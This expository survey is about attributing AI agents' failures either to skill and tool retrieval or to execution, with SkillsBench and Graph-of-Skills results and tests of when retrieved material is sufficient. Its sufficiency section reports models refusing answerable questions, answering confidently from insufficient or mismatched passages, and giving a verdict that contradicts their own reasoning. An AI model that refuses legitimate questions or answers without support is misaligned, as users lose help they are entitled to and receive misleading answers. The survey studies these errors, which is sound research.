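# Retrieval or execution: attributing the successes and failures of AI agents that use skills and tools

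## How agents are given skills and tools, and how they use them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. Developers extend agents with tools, which are functions or programs that return a result when the agent calls them. They also supply skills, which are reusable packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for a kind of task. Public collections of both are now too large for a model to read, so software usually has to select a few items for the task at hand. If the agent then fails, the cause may be poor selection or the agent's misuse of suitable items.

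### A task with three skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic marking. In one task, agents must find the days on which rivers flooded at measuring stations of the US Geological Survey (USGS). They have to download the water levels, find the level at which each station counts as flooded, and count the days on which the river reached it. The benchmark supplies one skill for each of these three steps.

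An attempt that uses these skills well goes roughly as follows. The harness is the software around the model that shows it material, runs its actions and enforces limits. It starts a fresh container (an isolated computer system with the task's files inside) and passes the request to the model. The model's context is everything it can read at a given moment. At the start, the context holds the request and, for each skill, little more than a name and a one-line description. The threshold skill is described as useful for "determining flood levels for USGS stations". This is close to the request, so the agent opens the skill, loading its full text into the context.

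The download skill is *Skillsbench usgs-data-download* from BenchFlow, the group that maintains the benchmark. It covers a Python package that fetches water levels at 15-minute intervals. The agent writes a short program and runs it by calling a tool, the terminal. The agent next uses BenchFlow's *NWS Flood Thresholds Guide*, which contains the web address of a National Weather Service table of all gauges and a warning that the table's rows have 44 columns but its header has only 43. The table can list four levels for each station: action, flood, moderate and major. According to the guide, the column to use is "flood stage", and a value of −9999 means that the station has no threshold. The counting skill, BenchFlow's *Skillsbench flood-detection*, has the agent take each day's highest reading, since a daily mean can hide a short peak, and report only stations with at least one flood day.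 The agent saves its answer and stops. A verifier, which is an automatic test, then decides whether the answer passes. A run is one such attempt, with its full record of actions and observations.

Now suppose the agent never receives the threshold skill. It has water levels at 15-minute intervals but no threshold to compare them with. It might invent a cut-off, such as the highest few percent of readings, but its counts would then be wrong and the verifier would record a zero.

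Suppose instead that the agent does receive the skill. It opens the skill, downloads the right table and matches the right stations, but doesn't remove the −9999 values that mark missing thresholds. Every river level is above −9999 feet, so the agent counts a flood every day at any station without a threshold. It would also count too many days if it read the "action stage" column, because action stage, the level at which monitoring starts, is usually lower than flood stage. With either error, the verifier records the same zero as it would if the skill had never arrived.

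A developer should improve the search, add to the library or work on the model, depending on which kind of failure occurred, but cannot tell which kind it was from the score.

### Libraries and retrievers

In the flood task, the harness had the three skills ready. Outside such tests, skills usually have to come from a library, the full collection of material an agent can draw on. Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 public skills across several sources, probably counting some more than once. In the sample they could download, the median instruction file was about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. At that length, putting every file into a model's context would take over two billion tokens.

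A retriever sits between the library and the agent, searching the library and returning candidates for each task. The bundle is the set of skills the agent finally receives for that task. The same arrangement works for tools, but a tool does something when the agent calls it, while a skill is mostly text and changes the result only if its contents change what the agent does.

### Five places to measure

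That leaves several points between library and verifier at which somebody could take a measurement. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate skills and tools, distinguishes five levels:

- Exposure: which candidates the agent can see or call. Was the threshold skill's name anywhere in its context?
- Retrieval: which candidates the retriever ranks highly for the current query. Did the threshold skill come near the top, or did a skill about flood insurance?
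- Activation: whether the agent loads a candidate or executes it. For a skill, this means opening it.
- Use: whether the agent follows the material, and how. Taking the wrong column is a failure here.
- Outcome: whether the task succeeds, and at what cost, delay and risk.

This order is typical but not fixed. A harness may list every skill's name before any search, so that exposure precedes retrieval, or it may show only what the search returned. In a long task, the sequence can also repeat at every step. An agent that has downloaded its water levels may search again for thresholds, and its new query depends on what it has learned, so an early mistake can cause a bad search later.

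As Zhang points out, skill names and descriptions in the context can change an agent's behaviour even if it never opens the skill. In the flood task, for example, an agent can learn from the threshold skill's description alone that the National Weather Service publishes flood stages and that they come in grades. An agent that had been about to invent a cut-off could then look for the published stages instead, and a log of opened skills would not show that the description had influenced it.

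The effect can presumably be harmful too. Zhang cites a study by Tank and Nama in which an agent passed some tasks without skills but failed them when skills were available, although it had not read the full text of any skill. But Tank and Nama ran each condition only once per task, so some of those reversals may be luck, and they had no condition with descriptions alone.

### Why one run proves little

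Luck affects an agent's results because the same agent can act differently on the same task. Zhang lists the sources of variation: the model samples its words at random, the servers that run it do not produce perfectly repeatable results, and the environment may change. Li and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model pick the most likely next token each time. They still do not claim to have eliminated the variation.

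Let *Y* be 1 if the verifier accepts a run and 0 if it does not. The probability that system *a* passes task *x* is then the expected value μₐ(*x*) = E[*Y*ₐ | *x*]. Researchers cannot observe this probability directly, so they estimate it with the pass rate, the share of runs that the verifier accepts. With *n* independent runs, the standard error of the pass rate is √(μ(1−μ)/*n*).

Three runs per task, the number SkillsBench uses, give only a very rough estimate of an agent's pass rate on that task. An agent with an even chance of passing will fail all three runs one time in eight, and will then appear unable to do the task. Averaging over many tasks gives a much more precise overall pass rate. SkillsBench has 87 tasks, so each system has 261 runs with skills and 261 without. When the pass rate is near one half, the 95% interval that Li and colleagues use is about six percentage points either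 way. Their formula treats the 261 runs as independent, although they are 87 groups of three runs on the same task.

Scores for the same model and harness can differ between evaluations. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in the OpenHands harness, passed 67.3% with skills. The same pairing scored 62.2% in Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026), a separate set of runs by an evaluation company. Chance or small differences in the set-up could account for much of that gap.

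### What SkillsBench measures

SkillsBench runs the same model in the same harness on each task, both with no skills and with the task's own skills in its container, and attributes the difference in pass rate to the skills. Each task consists of a request written by a person, a container with the data, a reference solution that proves the task solvable, and a verifier. The verifiers are deterministic test scripts and don't use a language model as a judge. SkillsBench estimates that 81 of its 87 tasks would take a specialist more than an hour without AI.

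Li and colleagues ran 18 configurations, each a model paired with a harness. The average pass rate rose by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. Every configuration improved, but by very different amounts. In OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained 4.1 points and GLM 5.1 gained 25.7. On the flood task, with three runs per configuration, passes rose from 1 of 54 runs (1.9%) without skills to 37 of 54 (68.5%) with them. Because one run passed without skills, a pass with skills does not prove that the agent needed them.

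The paper's explanation of the flood result is less reliable than the numbers. Its case study attributes the result to a skill that prescribes a Log-Pearson distribution, a statistical method for estimating how often floods of a given size recur. The published threshold and counting skills compare water levels with official flood stages and don't include that method.

The 16.6 points are probably too high an estimate of how much skills help agents in general. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the benchmark includes only tasks where skills helped when the reviewers tried them. Its skills are also better than most public skills, averaging 10.1 compared with 6.2 on a 12-point quality scale that Li and colleagues devised.

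Researchers disagree about how closely the skills fit the tasks. Li and colleagues required skills to cover a class of problems, banned task-specific file names and values from them, and checked for leaked solutions. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that the skills still fit their tasks far too closely. It gives the flood task as an example and says that the task's three skills together almost spell out the solution. The skill files support this objection for this task. The threshold and counting skills leave blanks for the stations and the state, but the files provide the data source, the defect in the table, the right column and the code for counting.

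Li and colleagues did not test whether irrelevant text of equal length would have helped as much as the skills did. In three of the configurations, they had agents write their own skills, and the pass rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. This is some evidence that not just any extra text would help, but it is not decisive, because in 10 of 12 runs they audited, the agent never mentioned the skills it had been given.

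The figures also apply to only one version of the benchmark. The first version of *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven configurations on 84 tasks and found a rise from 24.3% to 40.6%. The gain is nearly identical, but the tasks and models have since changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on improving skills automatically, reports that only 79 of the current 87 tasks were in an earlier set of 86, and that some of those 79 have new instructions, skills or environments. Scores from different versions are therefore not directly comparable. Among the 36 entries that Vals AI listed on 19 November 2026, the best reached 69.8% with skills, and the largest gain was 25.4 points.

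SkillsBench does not test retrieval. The harness places the task's own skills, usually one to three, in the container, so the agent has no library to search. The first failure in the flood example, in which the agent never receives the threshold skill, therefore cannot happen. The benchmark does test the later levels, because the agent still has to notice a skill, open it and apply it properly. Liu and colleagues divide the untested part into finding skills in a large collection and adapting general skills when nobody has written any for the task. They tested both by running the benchmark's tasks with a library of about 34,000 skills.

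### Two questions about failure

To explain why a run failed, somebody has to go through its record and find where things went wrong, such as a search that returned nothing useful or a −9999 that stayed in the table. Explaining why one system beats another involves probabilities, so it takes many runs of both systems, preferably with only one part different between them.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Suppose two agents differ only in their retriever, and over many runs the one with the better retriever passes the flood task 60% of the time and the other 40%. The better retriever then raises the pass rate on that task by 20 percentage points. But the weaker agent fails 60 of every 100 runs. If the better retriever never turns a success into a failure, it would prevent 20 of those failures, and the other 40 would happen with either retriever. The pass rates do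 not show which 20 it would prevent.

Those 20 points also don't measure how much skills help an agent. Zhang distinguishes between replacing one retriever with another, which shows the effect of better retrieval, and the SkillsBench comparison of skills with no skills, which shows the effect of having skills at all. If the old retriever was already finding the skills, an agent could gain a great deal from them and nothing from a new retriever.

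## Retrieval misses and incomplete retrieval

In the first version of the flood failure, the agent never received the threshold skill. The search may have missed it, or nobody may have written it. A better retriever can fix only the first problem.

### Two checks for every skill

A skill that a task needs can be missing from the bundle for two reasons. If the library doesn't contain the skill, there is a library gap, and no retriever could have delivered it. If the library contains the skill but the bundle doesn't, that is a retrieval miss. Partial retrieval describes a whole bundle, one that contains at least one needed skill but lacks at least one other that is in the library.

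A gap and a miss can occur on the same task. If nobody has written a threshold skill and the search misses the counting skill, better search would find the counting skill, but the agent would still have no flood levels to compare with its readings.

*Graph-of-Skills* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a retriever of the same name, describes real runs on the flood task. In one run, a search by meaning returned skills for text-to-speech and for moving between rooms in a simulated world, but none of the three flood skills, and the agent failed. All three skills were in the library, so these were retrieval misses. An agent that could browse the whole library opened all three and passed.

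### Recall, completeness and pairs

Let *O* be the set of items a task needs and *Bₖ* the first *k* items the retriever returns. Recall@k is the share of needed items that are in *Bₖ*, |*O* ∩ *Bₖ*| / |*O*|. Completeness@k is 1 if all of *O* is in *Bₖ* and 0 otherwise. Researchers average both over many tasks.

Suppose the retriever returns the download and counting skills but not the threshold skill. Recall is 67%, and completeness is zero. Retrievers with the same average recall can differ in completeness. One that returns two of three needed skills on every task has an average recall of 67% but never returns a complete set. Another that returns all three on two thirds of the tasks and none on the rest has the same average recall, but its completeness is 67%.

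In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has to find an issue in Linear, a project-tracking service, and then edit it. If retrieval returns only the editing tool, recall is 50% and the agent fails because it cannot find the issue. In the toolkits they examined, 504 of 1,181 tools need an identifier that only an earlier call can produce.

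*Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits the completeness measure to COLT, a tool retriever from 2024. *Data-Efficient Massive Tool Retrieval* (2024) proposes much the same measure, called Sufficiency@k, although whether a set of tools is sufficient also depends on which agent receives it.

Liu, Li and colleagues add a third measure, dependency-pair co-recovery. It uses a graph that links one skill to another when the first can produce something the second uses. Co-recovery is the share of linked pairs for which both skills are retrieved, counting only pairs whose skills are both needed and both in the library. In the flood task, suppose the graph links the download skill and the threshold skill each to the counting skill. A bundle with the download and counting skills contains one of the two pairs, so co-recovery is 50%. A bundle with the download and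 threshold skills has the same recall and completeness, but its co-recovery is zero because it lacks the counting skill, which uses both their outputs.

### How often sets are incomplete

Retrievers become much less likely to find every skill a task needs as the number of skills grows. *SkillRet* (Kang, Cho and Kim, 2026) tested retrievers on 4,392 artificial requests and a pool of 6,006 skills. With a small general-purpose model, the top ten results included every needed skill for 83.8% of requests that needed one skill, 25.8% of those that needed two and 1.8% of those that needed three. If the model had an independent 83.8% chance of finding each skill, it would find all three about 59% of the time. The actual rate is far lower, which suggests that a single search does badly when one request mixes several needs. Training the model on skill retrieval raised the three-skill figure to 42.1%.

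Splitting a request into parts and searching for each one separately may raise recall without retrieving every needed tool for many more requests. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) tests this on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which the median request needs six tools. Among the top 16 results, recall rose from 19.0% to 41.7%, but completeness rose only from 2.0% to 3.5%.

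Zhang also ran an agent on 60 of these tasks, once with the 16 tools that COLT ranked highest and once with only the labelled tools. With COLT's tools, the agent passed all 21 tasks for which the set included every labelled tool, but only 2 of the 39 for which it did not. With the labelled tools, it passed 26 of those 39, so missing tools, rather than harder tasks, account for most of the failures there. The agent failed the other 13 even with all the labelled tools.

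Missing a skill is probably less harmful than missing a tool. An agent in that experiment could not call a tool it had not received, but an agent without a skill can still try to write the code itself. One agent passed the flood task that way.

### Why the search overlooks needed items

The retrievers in Zhang's experiment missed tools in different ways. COLT ranked 58% of its missing tools between 17th and 50th, so a longer list or a better final ranking could recover many of them. In AnyTool, a language model browses the apps and their tools before choosing. It usually found the tool that the request named but stopped before collecting the ones that supply its inputs, which was the main cause in 162 of AnyTool's 241 incomplete sets. Plain similarity search mostly missed the named tool itself.

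Skills are also hard to retrieve because requests and skill files describe different things. A user asks for a result, such as a report, while the skill the agent needs may describe a procedure for reading PDF files. In *Imagine Before Acting*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) define the resulting error as a case in which a useful skill scores no higher than a less useful one. In their method, a language model works out what the task will require and writes imaginary skills for it, and the system then searches with both the request and the imaginary skills. On SkillsBench tasks with a library of 34,396 skills, this raised recall in the top five from 52.7% to 60.4%. Searching with the imaginary skills alone lowered it to 48.9%.

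The pass rate changed much less, rising from 48.1% to 49.7% with GPT-5.5 and from 37.1% to 38.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On the 84 tasks in that test, each rise amounts to little more than one task.

### How Graph-of-Skills works

Graph-of-Skills is designed to recover prerequisites that similarity search misses. Before any task arrives, the system reads each skill package and records details such as its name, purpose, inputs and outputs, and a language model fills in missing fields. If one skill's outputs match another's inputs closely enough, the system adds a dependency link from the first skill to the second. A language model then checks up to eight candidate partners for each skill. It can add more dependency links and three weaker kinds of link, which connect skills that people often use in sequence, skills with similar subjects, and alternatives for the same job.

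When a task arrives, the system first searches for skills that match it directly. One search uses an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A second search compares words, which helps with file formats and program names. The system combines the two scores and keeps the five highest-scoring skills as seeds.

Relevance then spreads from the seeds through the graph. Let **p** hold the starting scores of the seeds and **s** the current scores of all skills. The matrix *T* gives the share of each skill's score that passes to each of its neighbours. The system repeats the update

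**s** ← α**p** + (1 − α)*T*ᵀ**s**, with α = 0.2,

until the scores settle. The first term keeps returning some of the score to the seeds, so that relevance does not drift too far from the request. This is a form of Personalized PageRank, a variant of the method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. Liu, Li and colleagues let relevance also flow backwards along links, from a skill to whatever produces its inputs. Backward flow has full weight on dependency links and much less on the other kinds.

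The direction in which relevance flows affects which skills receive a score. Suppose the counting skill is the only seed, the threshold skill supplies one of its inputs, and a report-writing skill uses its output. If relevance flows equally in both directions, the scores settle at 5/9 for the counting skill and 2/9 for each neighbour. If relevance can only flow forwards, the threshold skill scores zero, however many times the system repeats the update.

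Finally, the system raises the scores of skills whose details directly match the request, then fills the bundle from the top of the ranking. The bundle can hold up to eight skills, with at most 2,400 characters each and 12,000 in total. Five full-length skills reach the total limit, so any irrelevant skill added through the graph can push out a useful one.

### Results with agents

Liu, Li and colleagues compared three ways of giving agents a library of 1,000 skills on SkillsBench. The first gave the agent the whole library to look through, the second searched it by meaning alone, and the third used Graph-of-Skills. The second and third used the same embedding model and the same limits on the bundle of skills. The study had no arm without skills, so it compares only ways of delivering them. Scores are average rewards out of 100, with partial credit on some tasks.

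| Model | Whole library | Search by meaning | Graph-of-Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0 | 19.3 | 31.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.2 | 10.4 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 27.4 | 21.5 | 34.4 |

Graph-of-Skills scored an average of 11.0 points higher than search by meaning. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the average lead was 2.9 points, and with GPT-5.2 Codex it was one episode out of 140. Liu, Li and colleagues ran each setting twice and did not test individual differences for significance.

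The advantage of Graph-of-Skills over giving the agent the whole library depends on the library's size. With 200 skills, GPT-5.2 Codex scored 32.5 with the whole library and 32.1 with Graph-of-Skills, so a retriever apparently doesn't improve the score when the library is small. With 500 skills the scores were 26.0 and 31.4, and with 2,000 they were 26.7 and 31.3. Graph-of-Skills also reduced token use. With 1,000 skills, GPT-5.2 Codex processed 3.19 million tokens per task with the whole library and 1.38 million with Graph-of-Skills.

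The search by meaning was surprisingly weak. It returned nothing useful in six of the ten cases that Liu, Li and colleagues examined closely, and its results for the flood task had no apparent connection to floods. In the test by Liu, Yang and colleagues, a small embedding model ranked about half of the labelled skills in its top five, even though the library was 34 times as large. Part of the 11-point lead may therefore reflect a poor baseline.

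Liu, Li and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time, using GPT-5.2 Codex and the 1,000-skill library. The full method scored 34.4, compared with 29.3 without any spread through the graph and 25.3 with forward spread only. Forward spread alone presumably did worse than no spread because it filled the bundle with skills that use a seed's output, leaving less room for better matches.

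Another version kept the spread but dropped the word search and the final re-ranking, and scored 26.7. Search by meaning, which has neither the graph nor these two steps, scored 21.5. The graph adds about five points and the two steps together add nearly eight, whether or not the other is present. More than half of the 12.9-point lead over search by meaning therefore comes from fairly ordinary improvements to the search.

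These numbers are noisy. If each version had two runs on each of the 87 tasks, as in the main comparison, and the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between two versions would be about five points. Using the same tasks for every version should reduce the error somewhat, but the five-point estimate for the graph is still not firm.

### The same comparison without an agent

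A second experiment avoids the noise from agents by examining only the bundles. Liu, Li and colleagues took the 87 SkillsBench requests and a library of 200 skills, and gave every version the same five seeds, re-ranking and space, so the versions differed only in their use of the graph. They built the graph three times and averaged the results. The figures below cover the 76 tasks for which the library contains at least one gold skill, meaning one that the benchmark's creators labelled as right for the task.

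| Use of the graph | Recall | Completeness | Pair co-recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward | 0.575 | 0.421 | 0.654 |
| None | 0.542 | 0.368 | 0.481 |
| Forward only | 0.490 | 0.311 | 0.362 |

The ranking is the same as with agents, which is good evidence that backward spread helps and forward spread alone does harm. But the graph's advantage in recall over plain search is only 0.033 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.066). Its advantage in co-recovery is much larger (0.654 against 0.481). Liu, Li and colleagues argue that this is why a small gain in recall can accompany a large gain in agents' scores, since an agent needs skills that work together and recall measures each skill separately.

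That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, since no agent used the bundles. Co-recovery also favours Graph-of-Skills by design. It counts pairs that the system's own graph links, and a method that follows those links will tend to collect both members. Nobody has drawn up an independent list of prerequisites for SkillsBench to check the links against.

Completeness allows a rough check on the size of the effect. The graph retrieved the complete set on about 32 of the 76 tasks, compared with 28 for plain search. Even if all four extra sets had turned a failure into a pass, the average over 87 tasks would have risen by 4.6 points. That is close to the five points the graph seemed to add with agents, but well short of its full 12.9-point lead over search by meaning. The offline test can't explain the rest of that lead, because it gave every version the same seeds and re-ranking.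 The close match with the five points may also be a coincidence, because the test took its seeds from word search alone and used a smaller library.

### When the links are wrong

Graph-based retrieval depends on the quality of the graph's links. In the offline test, links based purely on matching inputs and outputs gave a recall of 0.538, no better than plain search. The gain came from links that the language model had approved, and these are unstable. When Liu, Li and colleagues repeated the whole construction, two versions of the graph shared on average only about 30% of their combined links.

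Zhang ran Graph-of-Skills on tools instead of skills and found almost the reverse. The links that a language model added lowered recall on AppWorld from 47.4% to 36.6%. Graph-of-Skills completed 9.6% of the AppWorld sets, while plain search with the same embedding model completed 2.0%. On a second benchmark, whose tools don't declare their outputs, Graph-of-Skills completed 24.3% and plain search completed 27.2%.

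In *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries*, Kolluru and Sportsman (2026) found no benefit from their own skill graph. They drew its candidate links from skills with similar embeddings, and 98.6% of the linked pairs were already neighbours in the ordinary search, so following a link almost never led to anything new. Graph-of-Skills avoids part of this problem by matching inputs with outputs.

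Wrong links can also do harm. *CaSKG* (2026) points out that when relevance spreads through a graph, a bad link carries it to the wrong skills, and proposes testing links before they influence a search. Yu and You (2026), in *SkillDAG*, instead let the agent query the graph directly to see which skills depend on or conflict with one another. They report better results than Graph-of-Skills, and a ranking that held steady when the library grew tenfold.

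### The earthquake task

One SkillsBench task shows how hard it can be to attribute a failure to partial retrieval. The agent has to pick out the arrival of seismic waves in recordings and group the arrivals from the same earthquake. An agent with access to the whole library opened five relevant skills and passed. Two covered ObsPy, a Python package for obtaining and reading seismic data. The other three covered choosing a method for picking arrivals, running a model that picks them, and grouping the results.

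Graph-of-Skills retrieved those last three skills but neither of the ObsPy skills. The bundle also contained two irrelevant skills, including the flood-counting skill. The agent failed and received a reward of zero.

If the task needs the ObsPy skills, this is partial retrieval and not a library gap, since the other agent found both in the library. The result is awkward for Graph-of-Skills because backward spread is meant to recover prerequisites such as skills for obtaining data. Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that the retrieved set of skills was too incomplete to support the whole procedure.

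Their account doesn't prove that the missing skills caused the failure. ObsPy is a widely used package, so the model may have been able to use it without instructions. The agent may instead have failed at grouping the arrivals, for which it had a skill. The two runs also differed in much more than the two skills, because one agent could look through 1,000 skills and the other had a short bundle. Running the task many times with the failed bundle, with and without the ObsPy skills added, would show how much those skills matter.

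### What gold labels miss

All these measures rely on somebody's list of what a task needs. A retriever gets no credit for delivering an unlisted skill that would do just as well, and a usable bundle counts as a miss.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, used language models to look for such substitutes in a benchmark of 7,360 tool requests. They split each request into steps and found at least one unlabelled equivalent for 67.9% of the steps. On average, 5.3 combinations of tools could satisfy a request. In 14.5% of the requests with a substitute, an equivalent tool ranked in the top ten while the labelled tool ranked below the top ten, which ordinary scoring would record as a miss.

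The labels can also distort comparisons between retrievers. With the original labels, training a medium-sized embedding model on tool data appeared to raise its ranking score by 7.2 points. When Zhu and colleagues also gave credit for equivalent tools, the gain fell to 3.8 points. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model learning to prefer the labelled tool over others that would do the same job.

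For skills, estimates of the problem vary widely. Zhu and colleagues applied their method to an earlier version of SkillRet and found 10.8 valid combinations per request. Kang and colleagues audited SkillRet and found that only 6.7% of requests had a substitute among the skills they tested. Zhu and colleagues searched a library of 17,810 skills for ones that could handle one step of a particular request. Kang and colleagues tested whether two skills could replace each other in general, and compared only close neighbours in a smaller pool. A skill can easily pass the first test and fail the second. Both teams had a language model judge the skills from their files without running them, so the true figure is uncertain.

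*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) notes that in SkillsBench, other unlabelled skills may help without being full substitutes. The SkillsBench labels also list the skills a task uses directly and may leave out their prerequisites. And labelled skills don't always help. On SkillNet-Gym, another benchmark in the study by Liu, Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 passed 66.1% of tasks with the gold skills and 69.5% with no skills. A missing gold skill is therefore only a reason to suspect retrieval.

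Sometimes retrieval fails because the library does not contain the gold skill. The 87 SkillsBench tasks name 195 different gold skills, and 34 of these were absent from every library that Liu, Li and colleagues tested. Their list of error types includes misses and partial retrieval and omits library gaps, but their recall figures do separate library gaps from retrieval errors. Graph-of-Skills had a recall of 0.575 when they counted only gold skills in the 200-skill library, and 0.502 when they counted all gold skills. The entire difference comes from 11 tasks for which the library held no gold skill, so every retriever had to score zero on them.

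## When delivered material is sufficient for a task

Researchers have to define sufficient material before they can attribute a failure to retrieval or to execution. A bundle may be sufficient without every gold skill, if the agent doesn't need the missing ones, and even a complete set may not be enough for the agent to finish the task. Researchers use at least three definitions, and the same bundle can be sufficient under one and insufficient under another.

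### Three tests of sufficiency

Under the simplest test, the gold-item test, a bundle is sufficient if it contains every item that the benchmark's creators labelled as needed. This is the completeness measure applied to one task. The test needs no runs, but some labelled items may be dispensable. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) asked a model questions that each had three labelled paragraphs, one for each reasoning step. When they showed the model only two of the three, it almost never succeeded with the first two, but it often succeeded with either pair that included the last. All three pairs would fail the gold-item test.

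In a reader test, an informed person, or a model standing in for one, judges whether the material contains enough for the task. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines this test precisely for question answering. A set of passages is sufficient if, given the information in them, the question has some plausible answer. The rater doesn't need to know the right answer, and the answer in the passages doesn't have to be right, so a misleading passage can pass. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) creates such passages by replacing the answer in a gold passage with a plausible wrong one. In the flood task, a threshold skill with an instruction to use the "action stage" column would look complete to most readers but lead the agent to a wrong count.

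In a reference-agent test, sufficiency depends on an agent's results rather than a reader's opinion. Researchers choose an agent *r* and a threshold τ, and call bundle *B* sufficient for task *x* if μᵣ(*x*, *B*), the agent's probability of passing the task with that bundle, is at least τ. Li, Shung and Stadie measure the same probability without setting a threshold. They sample ten answers from a fixed model for each set of evidence and use the share of correct answers as the degree of sufficiency. In one case, a two-day-old boy had bilious vomiting and a swollen abdomen. The model named the right disease in two of ten attempts from his history alone, in four when given an X-ray as well, and in all ten when given both the X-ray and a biopsy.

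This test goes wrong when the agent succeeds for reasons unrelated to the material. In another of their datasets, the model only has to choose among four diseases, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. The weakest models averaged 81% on it, although most of the evidence sets were incomplete. If an agent already knew where to find official flood stages, even an empty bundle might count as sufficient.

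Subtracting the agent's success without any material removes this problem, but the result no longer shows whether the material was sufficient. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines a passage's utility as a model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy without it. A passage that states the full answer therefore has no utility for a model that already answers correctly without it. The measure is still useful for choosing passages because it shows what each one adds.

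### How models answer with and without sufficient context

Joren and colleagues wanted to know whether wrong answers came from poor passages or from poor use of good ones. They labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages by hand, without seeing the correct answers or any model's response. To test whether a model could do the labelling, they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example. Its labels matched the human ones 93% of the time, while checking whether the correct answer appeared in the passages matched them 81% of the time.

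Gemini labelled about 1,450 questions from three datasets by whether their passages were sufficient, and the answers of four models were sorted into correct, wrong and declined. The 2024 models were more accurate with sufficient passages, but when they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Better retrieval could not have prevented those errors, except where the passages or the official answer were themselves wrong. With insufficient passages, the models declined more often but also gave more wrong answers.

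When the rater judged the passages insufficient, 35% to 62% of answers were still correct, depending on the model and dataset. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to knowledge from training, but some of it remained after they removed questions that a model could answer without passages. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a model could guess correctly. In others, the passages gave part of the information needed and the model knew the rest. For example, one question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The passages named the film's actresses, and the model knew the role. In a few cases, the rater was wrong to judge the passages insufficient.

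*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that labeling passages as either sufficient or insufficient cannot record that they supplied only part of what was needed. It studies questions that the material partly covers, where a model should answer some parts and decline others.

The models in the 2024 study are out of date, but more recent tests still find both kinds of error. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told twelve small open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the passages lacked the answer. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient passages, and refused up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient passages. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a larger model, a Qwen with 235 billion parameters, also declined 12% of questions although it had enough information.

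*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 300 questions about features added to Minecraft after March 2025. The search library available to the models stopped at that date, so the right response was to admit not knowing. On average, models did so for 17.1% of the questions without retrieval and 56.4% with five retrieved passages. Larger models answered the answerable questions more accurately, but neither model size nor release date was significantly linked to admitting ignorance.

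When the models could judge whether the passages were sufficient and search again if not, the rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. After the first search, one model correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After further searches, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The experiment can't distinguish the effect of the model's judgement from that of the extra passages, but in another comparison, retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered the rate. This is concerning for agents because they routinely decide for themselves whether to keep searching.

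Labelling by model is also still difficult. Chen and colleagues gave the labelling instructions from the 2024 study to GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, and showed it pairs of closely matched sets of passages, one sufficient and one not. It scored 0.784, where 0.5 is chance. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 93%, because the pairs were built to be hard to tell apart and the model often gave both sets the same label, which counted as half a point. The result suggests that a rater can do well on ordinary examples and still struggle when passages are on topic but lack one fact.

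In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) instead used the gold-item test to examine how a nine-billion-parameter model checked 293 claims against stored evidence. The system wrongly reported a lack of evidence for 34 claims that the evidence could settle. For 33 of these, the model had received the complete labelled evidence. It failed to reach a verdict on 15 of the 33. It reached a verdict on the other 18, but the surrounding program overturned those verdicts because they broke a validation rule.

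One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model correctly refuted this in its written reasoning but entered "supported" in the verdict field. The program found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". Anyone who looked only at the final output would probably have blamed the search. These counts come from small stores in which the evidence was easy to find, so they don't show that retrieval is usually adequate. With the full collections of sources, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points.

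### Sufficient for which agent?

Suppose that with the same bundle, a strong model passes a task 80% of the time and a weak model passes it 15% of the time. If each model serves as its own reference agent and the threshold is 50%, the bundle is sufficient for the strong model but not for the weak one. In 100 runs each, the strong model's 20 failures count as execution failures and the weak model's 85 count as retrieval failures, even though the retriever delivered the same bundle in every run.

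The same material can reasonably be judged sufficient for one agent and insufficient for another, because agents differ in how well they understand it and fill in what it leaves out. A short note saying "use official flood stages" may be all that one model needs, while another needs the web address, the column and the meaning of −9999. If the library also holds a longer guide that would help the second model, the retriever should have delivered it to that model.

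The measurements partly support the argument that sufficiency depends on the model. Li, Shung and Stadie gave four models identical sets of evidence. On medical examination questions, average success ranged from 44% for the weakest model to 71% for the strongest. When choosing among four diseases, however, all four models scored between 81% and 83%, so the same evidence can also be about equally sufficient for different models.

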